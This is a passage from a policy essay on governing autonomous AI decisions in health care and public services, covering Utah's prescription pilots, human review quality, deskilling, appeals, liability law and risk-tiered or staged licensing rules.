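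The FDA could also regulate as a medical device software that sends renewals straight to a pharmacy. But Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots are therefore in a weaker position than the eye-screening system IDx-DR, because the agency has not authorized Doctronic's AI and could still decide to intervene. Another state that copied Utah would face the same risk.

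### First prescriptions and outside evaluators

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide treatment without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will offer physical therapy after childbirth, and Nolla Health will diagnose and treat acne. Nolla's pilot, priced from $4.99 a month, is the first in which an AI starts a treatment, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

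A first prescription is harder than a renewal because no doctor has made the diagnosis or seen how the patient responds to the treatment. Utah limits the risk by restricting Nolla to creams and other skin treatments. The AI must turn away or refer minors, patients with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. At first, two independent physicians must both approve each prescription, a much stricter test than Doctronic's, which requires approval from only one of two. Nolla's required agreement rate is lower than Legion's, but that may be reasonable because doctors can differ over which cream to try first, and a poor choice usually does little harm.

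The rule that the AI must miss no safety stops may not test much. If only ten of Nolla's first 300 patients are pregnant or otherwise excluded, an AI that misses a quarter of such patients on average could still catch all ten by chance. The state could add invented patients who should trigger a stop, which would test the AI on more cases without putting anyone at risk.

Nolla's terms also require the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians return to approving every prescription. Other agencies could copy this rule, as long as they also look for unreported harm.

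Mello complained in March that Utah planned no independent evaluation. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that she now sits on the state's health care AI advisory group and that the October expansion brought in outside evaluators. Technical auditors and academic health organizations will examine records of the AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed, and try to make its safeguards fail. An earlier outside test of Doctronic found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate it, although the office thought typical patients were at little risk. The evaluators should make the agreement figures more trustworthy, but they will need information from patients or hospitals to learn whether anyone fell ill.

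Doctronic's first 12 months ended in late October 2026. The office had said continuing would require a new decision, but public reports don't seem to show what it decided. An extension would be a good time to give Doctronic a numerical threshold, which Legion and Nolla already have, and to specify that the threshold refers to agreement with the first doctor.

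## Keeping review, appeal and responsibility working

An agreement like Doctronic's can set how many cases doctors review, but it can't ensure that they still read carefully after a thousand cases. A service that keeps human approval has to maintain the quality of that review for as long as the service runs, while one that gives up human approval needs other ways to find mistakes. Both should settle in advance who will compensate the people they harm.

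### What reviewers need

Reviewers' time is the most expensive requirement. Suppose an AI handles 100,000 cases a year, and each reviewer costs $40 an hour and can spend 1,500 hours a year on cases.

| Time per case | Reviewer hours | Full-time reviewers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 3,333 | 2.2 | $133,000 |
| 10 minutes | 16,667 | 11.1 | $667,000 |

If the AI gets 5,000 cases wrong, and reviewers catch 20% of the errors in two minutes but 60% in ten, the longer review corrects 2,000 more errors at about $267 each. That is worth paying to correct a dangerous prescription, but not a $20 overpayment. These catch rates are invented, but an agency could measure its own by randomly varying the review time. Research links time pressure to accepting bad advice, but it doesn't show how many minutes are enough. If the agency can tell which cases are risky, it could also use the 3,333 hours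 that two-minute reviews take to spend ten minutes on each of the 20,000 riskiest cases and skip the rest.

Reviewers also need to be able to overrule the AI without a penalty. There seems to be little direct evidence on this, but in the labeling experiment described earlier, people corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took a little extra effort. A manager who treats every override as a delay gives reviewers a stronger reason to agree. One remedy is to make approval take as much work as an override. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a recommendation that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, giving a reason other than that the AI recommended it. At 30 seconds each, notes on 100,000 cases would add 833 hours of work, so an agency might ask for them on a random tenth of cases.

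A reviewer who has only the information the AI used can add little. The child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania could spot faulty scores because they knew what the callers had said. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The algorithm might recommend fluids and an antibiotic that could kill a patient because its data don't show that he has kidney failure. A doctor who knows about the kidney failure can stop the treatment. Gathering extra information takes time. In a benefits office with 100,000 claimants, a six-minute phone call to one in ten would add 1,000 hours of work.

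An AI's explanation is no substitute for such facts. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in an AI even when its advice is wrong.

Reviewers who record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer should be less likely to anchor on it. But the evidence doesn't clearly favor doing this in every case, because the analysis of 52 clinical studies described earlier found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together. Recording judgments first is more useful for measuring how often the AI's answer leads reviewers to change a correct judgment. Doing this for a random tenth of cases, at eight extra minutes each, would take the agency 1,333 hours.

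Planting known errors among the cases takes much less time. Airports similarly project images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An agency that planted 500 errors would add 83 hours of review, at ten minutes each, plus the time to prepare the files. If reviewers caught 40% of them, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 36% and 44%. Each of eleven reviewers would see about 45 of the errors, enough to identify someone who catches almost none but too few to rank the others.

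The planted errors should include cases the AI missed as well as false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without it and 39% with it. The study was small and included far more AI errors than usual, but it suggests that a missing warning can mislead people as badly as a wrong one.

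Training alone doesn't seem to prevent this. The same review describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat. In another experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. So if an agency adds a second reviewer, she should not see the first reviewer's decision.

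### Signs that review has become nominal

An agency can see from its own logs when review may have become a formality, though each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The AI is rarely wrong | Plant known errors |
| Approvals within seconds | The case turns on one fact, such as a date of birth | See which documents the reviewer opened |
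| Equal time on easy and hard cases | The cases only look different | Have an expert time a sample |
| Fewer overrides when the queue is long | Busy periods bring simpler cases | Assign cases at random |

Two reviewers can have the same override rate but catch very different shares of the AI's errors. Suppose one AI gets 50 of 10,000 cases wrong, and its reviewer corrects 45 of them. Another AI gets 1,000 of 10,000 wrong, and its reviewer also corrects 45. If neither reviewer overturns a correct answer, both have an override rate of 0.45%, but the first leaves five errors and the second leaves 955. Planting known errors among the cases would reveal this difference, because the first reviewer would catch about nine in ten and the second fewer than one in twenty.

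For the same reason, an agency shouldn't set a target for overrides. A careless reviewer could meet it by overriding decisions at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes monitoring override rates alongside tests of how well clinicians work without AI, but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated either as a measure of safety.

### When reviewers lose their skills

People who rely on an AI may get worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centers began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Researchers compared the examinations these doctors did without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations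 before and 22.4% of 648 after. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

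| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The rate after the AI did not differ significantly from the rate before it in either group. But the trial can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors also did at most 25 examinations each in the last phase.

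The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using the AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would do little to help a hospital on the first morning after its AI fails, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

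AI may also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors. Those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The group was very small, and spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from weighing a disability claim. None of these studies shows how using AI affects caseworkers or judges.

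A plan for humans to take over also depends on having enough of them. If an AI decides 70% of an agency's claims and the agency has cut its staff to match, the agency will have less than a third of the people it needs when the AI fails. It should decide in advance which claims can wait, and rehearse the takeover. Having reviewers judge some cases before seeing the AI's answer would keep them in practice and show whether their unaided work is getting worse.

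### Notice, appeal and audit

When an AI decides alone, the person affected may be the first human to look at the decision. She needs to know that software made it, which facts and rule it used, who can change it and how long she has to ask for a review. Being told only "You do not meet the conditions" gives her nothing to check. The student in the Robodebt example would have seen what was wrong if the notice had read "We counted earnings of $1,000 in every fortnight from January to June."

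Even with good letters, appeals find only some of the mistakes. Unusually good figures exist for Britain's Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. People decide PIP claims, so the figures are better evidence about appeals than about technology. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right* (2024) reports that, of 780,000 claims in 2019/20, 92,200 led to a changed award on reconsideration and another 59,400 to a successful appeal, together about one claim in five.

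More recently, tribunals have overturned only 3% of initial decisions, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*. More than 3% may have been wrong, because a wrong decision counts towards that figure only if the claimant asks for reconsideration, gets no satisfactory answer, appeals, and wins at a hearing. Only 34% of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal, and DWP conceded 19% of those appeals before the hearing.

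*Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, gives older figures that allow a rough estimate of how many wrong decisions go unappealed. In those figures, 46% of claimants went on to appeal. DWP conceded 13% of the appeals, and claimants won 67% of those that reached a hearing. Suppose 1,000 people have been through reconsideration and the tribunal hears every appeal that DWP doesn't concede. Then 460 people appeal and about 328 of them (71%) succeed. If the 540 who didn't appeal would have won half as often as those who did, about 190 wrong decisions still stand. If they would have won a tenth as often, about 40 do. Appeal statistics can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, and they contain almost no information about claims that DWP wrongly approved.

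Reconsideration is itself a human review, but it seems to be a weak one. When claimants appealed against DWP's later reviews of their awards, DWP conceded 45% of cases before the hearing, even though it had already reconsidered them. New evidence may explain some of these reversals. But the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review* reports that officials who reconsider a PIP claim also rely on the original assessment, unlike those who redetermine a claim for Scotland's equivalent benefit. An official who started from an AI's summary of the case would have the same problem. A human reviewer should therefore look at the facts afresh.

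Review and appeal should also be quick, because some people will give up rather than wait. *PIP assessments continue to get tougher*, from the advice site Benefits and Work, reports that reconsideration took an average of 43 days in the latest quarter. The site's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reports a queue of almost 100,000 benefit appeals.

Random audits can find the errors that nobody appeals. The agency draws a sample from all its decisions, including approvals and unchallenged refusals, and two officials rework each case without seeing the result. Auditing 1,000 cases at 20 minutes per official takes 667 hours, a fifth of the time needed to review all 100,000 for two minutes each. If the auditors find 50 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%. They should also phone some of the people in the sample, because the file may omit the fact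 that made the decision wrong. A group that makes up 2% of claimants would supply only about 20 of the 1,000 cases, so the agency may need to draw extra cases from that group.

An audit can reveal faults that no single case shows, although it doesn't stop a mistake before it takes effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors couldn't see this pattern because they saw one alert at a time.

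Auditors also have to check whether the AI is predicting the right thing. Another US system chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system offered Black patients less help. An audit that checked only the cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. When researchers simulated a version that measured illness directly, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

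### Who pays for harm

A patient injured by a decision involving AI would traditionally sue the doctor. The patient has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the injury. As long as only some doctors use AI, that standard is uncertain. As in the thyroid example, a doctor may risk being sued whether she follows the AI or overrides it. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. In the United States, the lawyer James Hennessy told Managed Healthcare Executive that there is too little case law to predict how courts will assign liability, although doctors remain accountable to their licensing boards.

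A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be negligent itself, for example if it installs an untested system or gives reviewers no time to read. But when an AI decides alone, the patient may be unable to prove that any person was careless.

Product liability avoids that problem because the patient has to show that the product was defective, not that someone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this liability to software, including cloud software, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A hospital that develops an AI for its own use also seems to count as a manufacturer, even where the AI Act's oversight rules would not apply to it.

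Suppose an AI in the EU renews a blood thinner for a woman who should have stopped taking it, and she has a serious bleed. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the AI's logs and test results. The court must presume that the AI was defective if the company refuses, if the AI didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the technology makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. A doctor's approval of the renewal doesn't reduce what the company owes her, and the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability.

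The directive still leaves gaps. It defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. If a company discloses that its AI misses 3% of cancers, a patient whose cancer it misses may find it hard to prove the product defective. A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defense for some products. The directive doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination on their own, so a family that wrongly loses a benefit has to rely on the agency to repay it or on other laws.

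EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and many seem likely to be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the law covers AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't use the directive against a private company. The new rules cover products put on the market after 8 December. Older products stay under a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product.

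The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament over reviving it. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the center-right considers the AI Act sufficient. The Act allows fines but doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation.

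Insurance can ensure there is money to compensate injured patients, but an insurer has to estimate the risk first. Suppose each serious injury from a wrong renewal costs $500,000. If one renewal in a million causes such an injury, cover must cost at least 50 cents per renewal. If one in 10,000 does, it must cost at least $50, far more than the $4 Doctronic charges. As in the Utah example, it takes about 30,000 harmless renewals to rule out the higher risk. An insurer that has seen only a few hundred might set its price for the higher risk or exclude AI from the policy. A regulator could require proof of insurance before it lets an AI decide alone, so that patients' compensation doesn't depend on a young company staying solvent.

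A no-fault fund pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. New Zealand and the Nordic countries already compensate many injuries from medical treatment this way. The EU directive permits such schemes and lets countries set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products who can't get compensation from anyone. A country could finance a broader fund for AI with a small charge on each decision, and it would help the patient whose cancer fell within the advertised 3%. A flat charge would give a company little reason to fix a dangerous product, so the charge should rise with the number of injuries its product causes.

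None of these arrangements necessarily protects the person who signs. She is responsible for decisions she can't control if she can't limit her caseload, see the facts that would reveal an error, or stop the system. The EU directive lets a patient recover compensation from the developer, but the patient can still sue the doctor for negligence. National law may also let a developer that has paid the patient seek a contribution from others. Utah's waiver removes the threat of discipline by one state agency, but the doctor's name stays on the prescription.

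Matching liability to control would be fairer. A reviewer would answer for dangers she had the time and information to notice. An agency that allowed two minutes per case would answer for errors nobody could find in two minutes, and the developer would answer for defects in the AI. An agency can write much of this into its contracts now, by promising to cover legal costs and any damages for reviewers who followed its procedures. The logs that reveal careless approval would then also protect reviewers who had too little time to do the job properly.

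## Writing guidance that fits the context

A contract can settle who pays for a mistake, but a regulator still has to write the rule on when an AI may decide alone. That rule could take four forms, and most real rules mix them.

| Form of rule | Best reason for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A human makes every consequential decision | People know whom to hold responsible | Review may be nominal, or impossible where staff are scarce |
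| The AI must meet a performance standard, with no human required | It measures what people actually get | It needs a known right answer |
| The human's role depends on a risk tier | It saves reviewers' time for the decisions that matter most | Agencies may understate the risk |
| A license widens as evidence accumulates | Use can begin, under supervision, before the evidence is complete | Someone has to monitor every stage |

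### A human every time, or a test and no human

Requiring a human is the easiest rule to write, and the public seems to want it. In 2025 the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission on AI in health care. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes workshops in which 78 members of the public regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI, but put accuracy first. These priorities conflict when an AI is so accurate that human reviewers add more errors than they remove. A regulator who still requires a human then needs another reason, such as giving people someone to hold responsible, which is a good reason in a criminal court but a weak one for reading an eye photograph.

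A performance standard would instead set a result, such as requiring a clinic to detect 90% of tuberculosis cases among the adults it screens. An AI alone or a nurse with an AI could qualify, so the regulator wouldn't have to rewrite the rule whenever the technology improved. But such a standard is useless for decisions like parole, where nobody learns the right answer in most cases. An average can also hide a group that the AI serves badly. Suppose a benefits system must decide 95% of 10,000 claims correctly. It gets 96% right among 9,700 of the claims, but only 65% among the 300 from people with a rare illness. It passes with 95.1% overall, although it gets 105 of those 300 claims wrong. The standard would need a separate minimum for each group the regulator has reason to worry about.

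### Canada's four impact levels

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department scores each system's risk before using it, and the resulting tier determines who has to make the final decision.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects | Final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Brief and reversible | AI may decide alone | Nobody in particular |
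| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | AI may decide alone | Nobody in particular |
| III | 51–75% | Ongoing and hard to reverse | Human | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible | Human | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The directive has several features worth copying. Departments must publish their scores, and at Level II and above they must have qualified experts review the system. The government keeps the right to test a supplier's software. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to systems that merely assist officials, so a department can't escape it by leaving an official in charge.

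The scoring is less convincing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* adds up 65 answers about risk, worth at most 169 points. Questions about the system's impact, including whether anyone can reverse the decision, are worth at most 52 points, and questions about data are worth 55. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36% of the total. That would put it at Level II, where it could decide without a human. In practice it would probably score more, because such systems use personal data. A regulator could fix the problem by letting the worst answer set a minimum level. A decision that could take away someone's home would then start at Level III, however good the data were.

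### Can agencies game the tiers?

Canada's tool gives departments some room to lower their own risk scores. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and when they don't know an answer, they are supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. Knowing less about a system can therefore make it look safer. A department also gets 15% off its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, such as consulting people and keeping audit trails. An audit trail is valuable, but it doesn't make an eviction easier to reverse. Yet the deduction would lower a score of 58% to about 49%, apparently enough to move the system from Level III to Level II and end the need for a human decision.

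HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the UK commission's finding that makers declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest-risk class of device, so regulators know little about their risks. The commission wants some of these products to face more than self-registration and the MHRA to be able to fine companies that break the rules.

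The lower the chance of being caught, the larger a fine must be to deter. If a company saves $200,000 by understating its product's risk and the regulator checks one product in twenty, the fine has to exceed $4 million. A smaller fine would work only with more frequent checks. Fining a government department mostly moves public money from one part of government to another, so suspending its system would probably work better.

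Two changes to the questionnaire would also make it harder to game. Unknown answers could take the highest score, which would give departments a reason to find out. Departments would also have to classify the whole process, from the data to the effect on the person. Otherwise a department could call a fraud score harmless because the score itself doesn't stop payments, even if officials stop them whenever the score is high. These changes won't end gaming, but agencies can also game a rule that requires a human every time, by hiring people to click "approve".

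### Licenses that widen

The UK commission's best-known proposal, from September 2026, is to treat a new medical AI somewhat like a learner driver, with close supervision and tight limits until it is shown to be safe enough for fuller authorization. HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026) had reported in June that the commissioners wanted AI agents to prove themselves over time before taking on riskier work, as a junior doctor does.

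The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). On staged authorization, however, it committed only to exploring the idea. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December on handling changes to AI devices and a consultation in 2027 on classifying them. Fuller authorization would not necessarily mean that the AI decides alone. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, said patients want to know that AI "supports rather than replaces clinicians".

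A proposal in the United States would go further and license the AI itself. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues that the FDA's device rules suit narrow tools better than language models. One reason, according to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, is that one company may build a model, another adjust it and a third add features, so nobody is clearly accountable for the result. The license would follow the way states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, many of whom work under supervision. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial by Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), calls the proposal a "clever thought experiment" that could replace or complement FDA clearance.

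In a 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*, Oscar Freyer, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues in Dresden reached a similar idea from European device law. They argued that rules written for devices with one fixed purpose are a bad fit for medical AI agents, which combine a language model with tools such as databases and image-reading software. They suggested that regulators could choose not to enforce some requirements in the short term. Later, regulators could offer alternative routes to approval, or qualify agents much as they qualify medical professionals, with more autonomy for those that perform safely.

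The comparison with doctors is helpful but has limits. Medical exams test a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners assume that someone who passes will handle the rest sensibly. That assumption is riskier for an AI, which may solve a very hard case and then misread an abbreviation. An AI's license should therefore list the specific tasks it may perform. The regulator would also need to decide which software updates change the AI enough that it must be tested again.

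Liability would change with the license. According to Medical Dialogues' *From software to practitioner*, the supervising clinician and her institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk work, and the developer would be liable for lower-risk work that the AI does with some autonomy. This places liability with whoever controls the work, but it also gives a company a reason to require a doctor's sign-off indefinitely so that it avoids liability. A regulator could prevent that by making the developer liable for defects at every stage. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a US advocacy group, would require AI providers to carry the equivalent of malpractice insurance and post a bond.

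The commissioners also discussed basing the rules on how autonomous an agent is, and asked for work on what other factors the rules should consider. Autonomy alone is a poor guide, because an AI that sends appointment reminders without supervision is much less dangerous than one that advises a judge on bail.

### Seven questions in a fixed order

A regulator could combine the four forms by answering seven questions about each type of decision.

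| Question | What to do if the answer is bad |
|---|---|
| 1. What would people get without the AI? | If it is clearly better than the AI, don't let the AI decide |
| 2. Can someone undo an error? | A human decides, unless no human is available and waiting is just as dangerous |
| 3. Does the decision grant something or take it away? | The AI may grant, but a human makes the decisions that take something away |
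| 4. Will anyone learn the right answer? | A human decides, unless the stakes are small and everyone affected freely accepts the AI |
| 5. How well does the AI perform on local people? | Don't use it until a local test shows that it improves on the answer to question 1 |
| 6. Does human review reduce the harm from errors? | If it does and reviewers are available, a human approves the cases where it helps |
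| 7. Can people refuse the AI or appeal? | Create a way to do so first, or have a human decide |

If every answer is good and human review adds nothing, the AI decides and humans audit a sample. If mistakes are dangerous mainly in one direction, or the AI can reliably separate easy cases from hard ones, the AI decides only the favorable or clear cases. If errors are irreversible or nobody will ever know the right answer, a human decides with AI advice. If the AI fails its local test, or its advice makes human decisions worse, the agency shouldn't use the AI.

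An agency can answer the first four questions with little more than knowledge of the service, and the answers limit what the AI may do. The next two need expensive tests, so it makes sense to leave them until the agency knows whether the AI could be allowed to decide at all. Appeals come last because they find only some mistakes and can't fix a bad system.

This order is open to dispute. Emanuel and his co-authors would presumably put performance first, since they think a doctor should step aside once an AI alone does better. Under this order, an excellent test result can't lift the limit that the earlier questions set, so an AI that predicts arrests very accurately still isn't allowed to jail anyone.

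### Six decisions

| Decision | Without the AI | Can someone undo an error? | Grants or takes away? | Right answer known? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a stable prescription | A delay or a hurried approval | Usually | Grants | Partly, from later tests | AI decides clear cases |
| Tuberculosis screening, no radiologist | Nobody reads the X-ray | Partly | Grants or withholds a laboratory test | Yes if flagged, rarely if cleared | AI decides, with audits |
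| The same screening in a well-staffed city | A radiologist within days | Partly | Grants or withholds a laboratory test | Yes if flagged, rarely if cleared | AI decides clear cases |
| A small consumer claim | A long wait, or giving up | Yes, with money | Both at once | Rarely | AI decides, with audits, if both sides agree |
| Pretrial detention | A judge | No | Takes away | Only for people released | Human decides with AI advice |
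| Stopping a disability benefit | An official | Only partly | Takes away | Sometimes | Human decides with AI advice |

Granting a prescription renewal isn't always safe, because a drug that the patient should have stopped taking can hurt her. A clear case for renewal by AI would therefore involve a low-risk drug, recent test results where they matter, and no new symptoms. Doctors would still have to approve even these renewals until the AI had met a threshold like those in Utah. People will disagree about a patient who won't share her medical record. Someone who worries most about missed doses would renew anyway, as Utah does, while someone who worries about undetected kidney disease would insist on a visit.

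In the district without a radiologist, the AI only chooses who gets a laboratory test, and without it nobody would read the film. A missed case is serious because the patient may infect others before she comes back, but she would have been missed without the AI too. Auditing the AI is difficult because so few of the people it clears have tuberculosis. In the earlier screening example, the more sensitive threshold cleared 750 people, one of whom had the disease. An auditor who tested 75 of them would find that person only one time in ten, and would have to test about 7,500 cleared people to expect ten missed cases. Districts that use the same software should therefore pool their audits. If the district wanted to screen children under 15, whom WHO's recommendation doesn't cover, it should not use the AI until someone had tested it on them.

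The city could use the same software and reach a different answer. If only one person in 1,000 there had tuberculosis, instead of the district's ten, the city would need about 270 laboratory tests for each case it found, compared with about 28 in the district, even with the same accuracy. A radiologist who read the flagged films could cancel many of those tests. She might also notice a lung tumor, which software built for tuberculosis may not detect. So the AI would clear the films with the lowest scores and she would read the rest. Some people would let the AI decide everything in the city too, if a local test showed that her reading removed few errors. Others would have her read every film because the city can afford it.

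A dispute over a kettle has no favorable direction, because whatever one side wins, the other loses. There is also often no right answer to check, so a human would normally decide. As an exception, the AI may decide if both sides agree after the dispute has begun and anyone who asks gets a free rehearing by a judge. Auditors would have judges decide a sample of the same claims without seeing the AI's answers. Someone who believes that any court judgment needs a human behind it would disagree with Briggs even about a kettle, however accurate the AI was.

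A judge should decide pretrial detention, because the answers to almost all the questions count against leaving it to an AI. The court should keep a risk score only if a local experiment shows that it improves judges' decisions. The experiment in Dane County did not clearly show this. Letting an AI release low-risk defendants immediately, as some propose, would grant liberty, but if a release is a mistake, someone who had no say in it could be injured. A legislature could get part of the same benefit without AI by listing minor charges that lead to automatic release.

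An AI could extend a disability award for someone whose condition won't improve. Only an official should stop an award, after speaking to the claimant and on evidence other than a score. Payments could also continue during an appeal. Suppose an agency stops 1,000 benefits of $800 a month, 300 of them wrongly, and keeps paying everyone for three more months. It spends $1.68 million on the 700 people who weren't entitled to the money, or $5,600 for each of the 300 people it protects. A reasonable taxpayer might think that is too much, though a reasonable claimant who could lose her home in those three months would probably disagree.

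### Permissions that depend on a shortage

The district's permission should change if it hires a radiologist, but the district need not switch the software off when she arrives. A regulator should record which of two reasons justified each permission. If the AI does as well as a radiologist, the permission didn't depend on the shortage and can continue after she starts work. If the AI does worse than a radiologist but is better than having nobody, the permission should end once she can do the work.

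For the second kind, the regulator could write the rule like this:

- The permission applies where no qualified person can read a film within seven days, which the district measures every year.
- It lasts two years, and someone other than the district or the supplier decides whether to renew it.
- Once readers have met the seven-day limit for six months, patients can ask for a human reading and the radiologist takes the cases that the AI refers.
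- Over the next year, the district tests whether her review of the other films reduces harm, and requires it where it does.

The seven days and the other figures are only illustrations, but the rule needs to measure actual waiting times in the district rather than a national average, and the change needs to be gradual. A district that lost a cheap service on the day it hired someone would have a reason not to hire.

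Critics fear that such permissions will become permanent, and an expiry date alone won't prevent it. Ending a permission would leave patients with nobody, so almost any minister would renew it. Renewal therefore has to place a burden on the government or the supplier. A ministry could be required to publish how many people it had hired before it could renew, and a small charge on each AI decision could go into a fund for wages. In a region with 500,000 AI consultations a year, a charge of 20 cents would raise $100,000, enough for ten more health workers at $10,000 each, which is a small gain. The supplier or the ministry would have to pay the charge, since even 20 cents may keep a poor patient away.

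Hodges (2026) argues in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* that one policy should address both the shortage of clinicians and the rise of autonomous AI. If so, a license that cites the shortage should also include the government's plan for dealing with it. Some permissions may still last for decades because the shortage lasts that long. That would be a failure to hire people, which taking the AI away wouldn't correct.

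### Evidence for widening or withdrawing permission

A regulator should give an AI more freedom one task or drug group at a time, based on its results. The regulator should look for enough cases given how serious the harm could be, follow-up of the people affected, separate results for groups that the AI might serve badly, and an audit by someone the company doesn't employ. There is good reason to stop reviewing every case if most of the reviewers' overrides were wrong and the errors they caught were minor.

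Withdrawal should be quicker, and the regulator should set the trigger in advance. Suppose it allows harmful errors in 1% of decisions and audits 400 cases a month, so that it would expect four harmful errors a month at the allowed rate. If it suspends the permission whenever a month has nine or more, chance alone will cause a suspension about one month in fifty. If the true rate doubles, the rule will lead to a suspension within three months about four times in five, and if the rate triples, it will usually do so in the first month. A lower trigger would act sooner but interrupt good services more often. Some events should lead to suspension regardless of the error count, such as a company changing the model without telling anyone or refusing to hand over its logs.

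Suspension normally means humans approve every case again. In the district without a radiologist, no one is there to do that, and stopping the service completely would again leave patients with no reading at all. The regulator could require the supplier to keep the last version that passed its tests and return to it during a suspension. If no version is safe, the regulator still has to stop the service.

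### What a regulator with few staff can borrow

Monitoring at this level may strain even a rich country. Jennifer Dixon sat on the UK commission and runs the Health Foundation, a charity that supported the commission's research. She says the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

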